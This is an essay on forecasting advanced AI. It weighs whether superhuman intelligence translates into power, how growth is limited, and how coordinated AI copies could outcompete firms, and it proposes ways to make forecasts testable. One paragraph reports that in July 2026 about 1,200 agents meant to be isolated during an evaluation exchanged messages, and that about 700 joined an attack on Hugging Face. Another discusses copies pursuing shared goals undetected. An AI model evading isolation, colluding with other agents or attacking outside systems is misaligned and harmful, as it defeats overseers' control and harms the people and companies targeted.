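If intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, the claim that a superintelligence would get what it wants is true by definition and can't be used to predict anything. If it means skill at abstract problems, the claim needs evidence, and human history offers little. Physicists have this skill but don't run the world. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, though Britain, which had many people like him, built an empire. Patel argues that influence comes mostly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to cooperate. He thinks games such as Go give a false impression because their designers isolate strategic reasoning from everything else.

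Patel's argument is weaker where solving a problem is itself a way of taking control. For example, a machine that finds an unknown flaw in a bank's software needs a connection to the bank's computers but not anybody's trust.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect its largest effects to take decades, because inventing methods, building applications and adopting them happen at different speeds. Even with advanced AI, they expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a summary of their debate with the *AI 2027* group, they don't assume that a more capable system is more powerful, because institutions, incentives and rules determine who uses it and for what.

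In *AI 2027*, however, the machines get past these obstacles partly because governments give them influence. According to the same summary, the American and Chinese governments set up special economic zones without some of the restrictions that would slow adoption. This is a sound way to build a forecast, since a reader can judge the political decision separately from the technology.

The disagreement rests on two views of economic growth. In one, individual cognitive ability is the main limit on technology, as Good's argument implies and Bostrom has suggested, so growth takes off once machines surpass people in enough mental tasks. In the other, ability is one limit among many, along with instruments, factories, energy and all the tools people use to make new tools. If every engine and telephone had vanished in 1950, growth would have stopped and could not have resumed until engineers rebuilt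 them, however clever those engineers were.

Recent history gives the second picture some support. Computers overtook people at arithmetic and storing facts decades ago, yet world growth fell from above 5 percent a year in the 1960s to about 3 percent in the 2010s. But slower population growth explains part of that fall, and arithmetic may never have held engineers back. If weak links limit output, growth might also respond little until machines can do nearly everything. The record therefore shows that superhuman ability at some mental tasks isn't enough for a take-off, but it doesn't rule out a later one.

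People who worry about influence can answer Patel by pointing to many copies of one system working together, rather than a single brilliant machine that outwits everyone. One reader of his essay replied that thousands of nearly identical copies with the same goals could pursue them in ways that people would struggle to prevent or even detect. A human organisation has to combine the skills of different people, and whoever is best placed to direct the others ends up in charge. Copies of one system could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's feel for people. Patel himself expects automated firms to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways.

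Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, model such competition. They distinguish competence, which is how good the members of a firm are at its tasks, from coordination, which is how well they work together. In their introductory example, output per member is highest when the firm has

best size = 1.75 / (1 − *c*) − 1

members, where *c* is their average coordination. At 0.75, the value for most of the human workers in the example, the best size is 6. It rises to 34 at 0.95 and to 174 at 0.99. From 1 upwards there is no best size, because every extra member makes the others more productive.

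Competence doesn't appear in this formula. If every member becomes twice as competent, the firm produces twice as much, but it gains nothing more from being large. So in this example, greater cognitive power alone would never produce a giant firm of machines, while better coordination could, even if cognitive power stayed the same.

A team can also be more competent than any of its members. Imas and colleagues imagine coders who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers with the opposite scores. Because the work needs both skills, each person alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of each averages 5 in both skills, so its competence is 5. An AI that scored 3 in both would outperform any of these people working alone, but a firm made up only of its copies would do worse than an equally large and well-coordinated mixed human team.

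Copies of one model can share what they know directly and have no careers of their own to pursue, which should help them coordinate. But so far AI agents have often coordinated badly. Imas and colleagues cite studies in which systems of several agents failed on 41 to 87 percent of tasks, and in which adding agents lowered performance by 39 to 70 percent on planning problems whose steps depend on one another. They write that whether AI will pass the threshold of 1 is an empirical question.

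AI agents have already coordinated without permission. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, as METR reported that August. The attack shows that a large number of agents could affect the outside world without anyone's permission. It doesn't show that they had more cognitive power than people, because skilled human hackers break into companies too.

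Appealing to coordinated copies is therefore a good answer to Patel, but it shifts the argument from power to the number of copies and their organisation. A forecaster who relies on it has to say how many copies there would be, how well they would work together and what they could reach.

An argument is suspect if the word "powerful" changes meaning between its premises and its conclusion. An example is "The machine will be far more powerful than any person. The more powerful side usually wins. So the machine will win." In the first premise, "powerful" means able to solve harder problems. The second premise is plausible only if "powerful" means having more money, soldiers or allies. A reader can test such an argument by replacing "powerful" with "able to solve harder problems" throughout. The second premise then becomes "The side that can solve harder problems usually wins", which needs evidence,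 and Trevithick's life is an example against it.

### Premises that fit every outcome

A prediction that machines will think a hundred times faster than people can be tested by timing them. A prediction that machines will be "vastly more intelligent than any human" is much harder to disprove. The forecaster can say the machines were powerful enough if they cure a disease, and that the disease may have been harder than anyone realised if they don't.

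Narayanan and Kapoor's description of superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized" seems too strong for the kind of power discussed here. Machines that solved problems on which large groups of able people had stopped making progress would have a real advantage, even if nobody could say how large it was. But a power premise has no unit of measurement, and unless the forecaster adds one, it gives no definite prediction.

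To learn from events, a forecaster needs to say beforehand what powerful machines would probably achieve. For example, she might give a 50 percent chance that machines will be powerful by 2030, a 50 percent chance of a cure for some disease by 2035 if they are, and a 10 percent chance if they aren't. If 2035 passes without a cure, her probability that the machines were powerful should fall to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.45), or about 36 percent. Without those estimates for the cure, she could decide afterwards that the disease was beyond even a superintelligence, and she would learn nothing from the missing cure.

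A forecaster can usually repair such a premise by naming the problems, the date and the result that would count against it. She could replace "AI will have superhuman power in mathematics by 2031" with "Mathematicians have spent at least 100 person-years on each of these 50 open problems. AI will solve at least 40 of them by the end of 2031. If it solves fewer than 20, my premise was wrong." She should publish the list in advance, because otherwise anyone can later pick out the problems that AI happened to solve.

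She also needs to work out how many of the problems machines could solve without greater power. Suppose mathematicians alone would solve 2 of the 50 problems in that time, leaving 96 percent unsolved. If fast or numerous machines sped up research tenfold, about 0.96^10, or 66 percent, would remain unsolved, so 17 or so solutions would be no evidence of power. Solving 40 this way would require research to go about 39 times faster. If other evidence showed that it was going only ten times faster, 40 solutions would be strong evidence of power. This calculation assumes that all the problems are equally hard. If some are much harder than others, such machines would probably solve fewer than 17 with a tenfold speedup.

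If tests in a field are slow, the forecast's deadline has to leave time for them. Alternatively, the forecaster could name a result that would be available sooner, such as how well the machine predicts the outcomes of smaller trials before they begin.

Forecasts of slow change need the same treatment. Narayanan and Kapoor write that they have tried to make predictions that can show whether AI is behaving like normal technology, although they attach no probabilities. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their later companion to the essay, discusses why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. Both sides could still state what they expect by the same date, such as the share of hospitals that will let AI prescribe drugs. An observer could then see whose forecast was more accurate without adopting either view.

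Another possible repair is to use the gap between the median expert and the best one as a unit, and count how many such gaps lie between the best expert and the machine. If the median mathematician solves 10 of 100 problems, the best solves 40 and the machine solves 70, the machine is one gap above the best. Chalmers's comparison with the distance between a person and a mouse is a looser version of this method.

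The answer, however, depends heavily on the test. On a harder set, the median mathematician might solve none, the best mathematician 5, and the machine 35, which would put the same machine six gaps above the best human. Gaps are therefore useful for comparing machines on the same test, but a phrase such as "three gaps above the best human" means little unless the test is named.

### Other ways to classify the machines

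A forecaster could assess a machine's abilities separately instead of using the single category of power. For drug development, these abilities might include choosing a biological target, designing a molecule, handling laboratory equipment and running a trial. Assessing each one would prevent the forecaster from treating success at designing molecules as evidence of the other abilities, and would show which ability was most likely to hold the work back.

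But a profile doesn't show how the abilities combine. The coder in Imas and colleagues' example has an average score of 5 but a competence of 1.8, so a forecaster who used the average would overestimate her competence almost threefold. A profile based on human abilities may also leave out abilities that only machines have, such as comparing every line of ten thousand documents at once.

Imas and colleagues propose a classification of their own, in which the type of AI depends on its competence and its coordination:

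- Minimal AGI at least matches the average person in both, but doesn't surpass the best person at every task.
- Supercompetent AI surpasses every person at every task, but firms made up of it don't keep gaining from size.
- Supercooperative AI doesn't surpass the best person at every task, but its firms become more productive per member the larger they grow.
- ASI, or artificial superintelligence, surpasses every person in both competence and coordination, and its firms also keep gaining from size.

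This usefully separates two routes to economic importance. In the model, firms may shrink as AI becomes more competent, because a manager can do more with fewer people. Passing the coordination threshold, however, can suddenly favour very large firms that consist mostly of AI. A forecaster could look for signs of either change in real companies. Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios aren't empirical forecasts, and call the formula behind the introductory example a little "ad hoc".

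The scheme is also limited for comparing speed with power, because it doesn't treat speed separately and it measures competence against the best individual. A supercompetent machine might therefore solve nothing that a large group of people couldn't. The scheme would suit a forecast about the structure of firms better than one about scientific discovery.

Luuk's simulation suggests a different division, into an agent's intelligence, the knowledge it already has and the actions it may take without approval. This separates permission from ability, so the meaning of "power" is less likely to change unnoticed. It is also useful to governments, which can require approvals or restrict access to knowledge even if they can't limit intelligence. But it still lacks a unit of intelligence that forecasters can use, and it leaves out speed and the number of copies.

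A forecaster can combine these schemes by listing several abilities and asking, for each one, whether the machine is faster than people or can do what they can't. But if she listed eight abilities, and each required a speed-up factor, a cost per copy and a list of the hardest problems solved, she would have to make 24 estimates, and she would be guessing at most of those outside programming and mathematics. It would be more practical to profile only the two or three abilities that most affect her result, which she could find by changing each estimate in turn and seeing how much the result changes.
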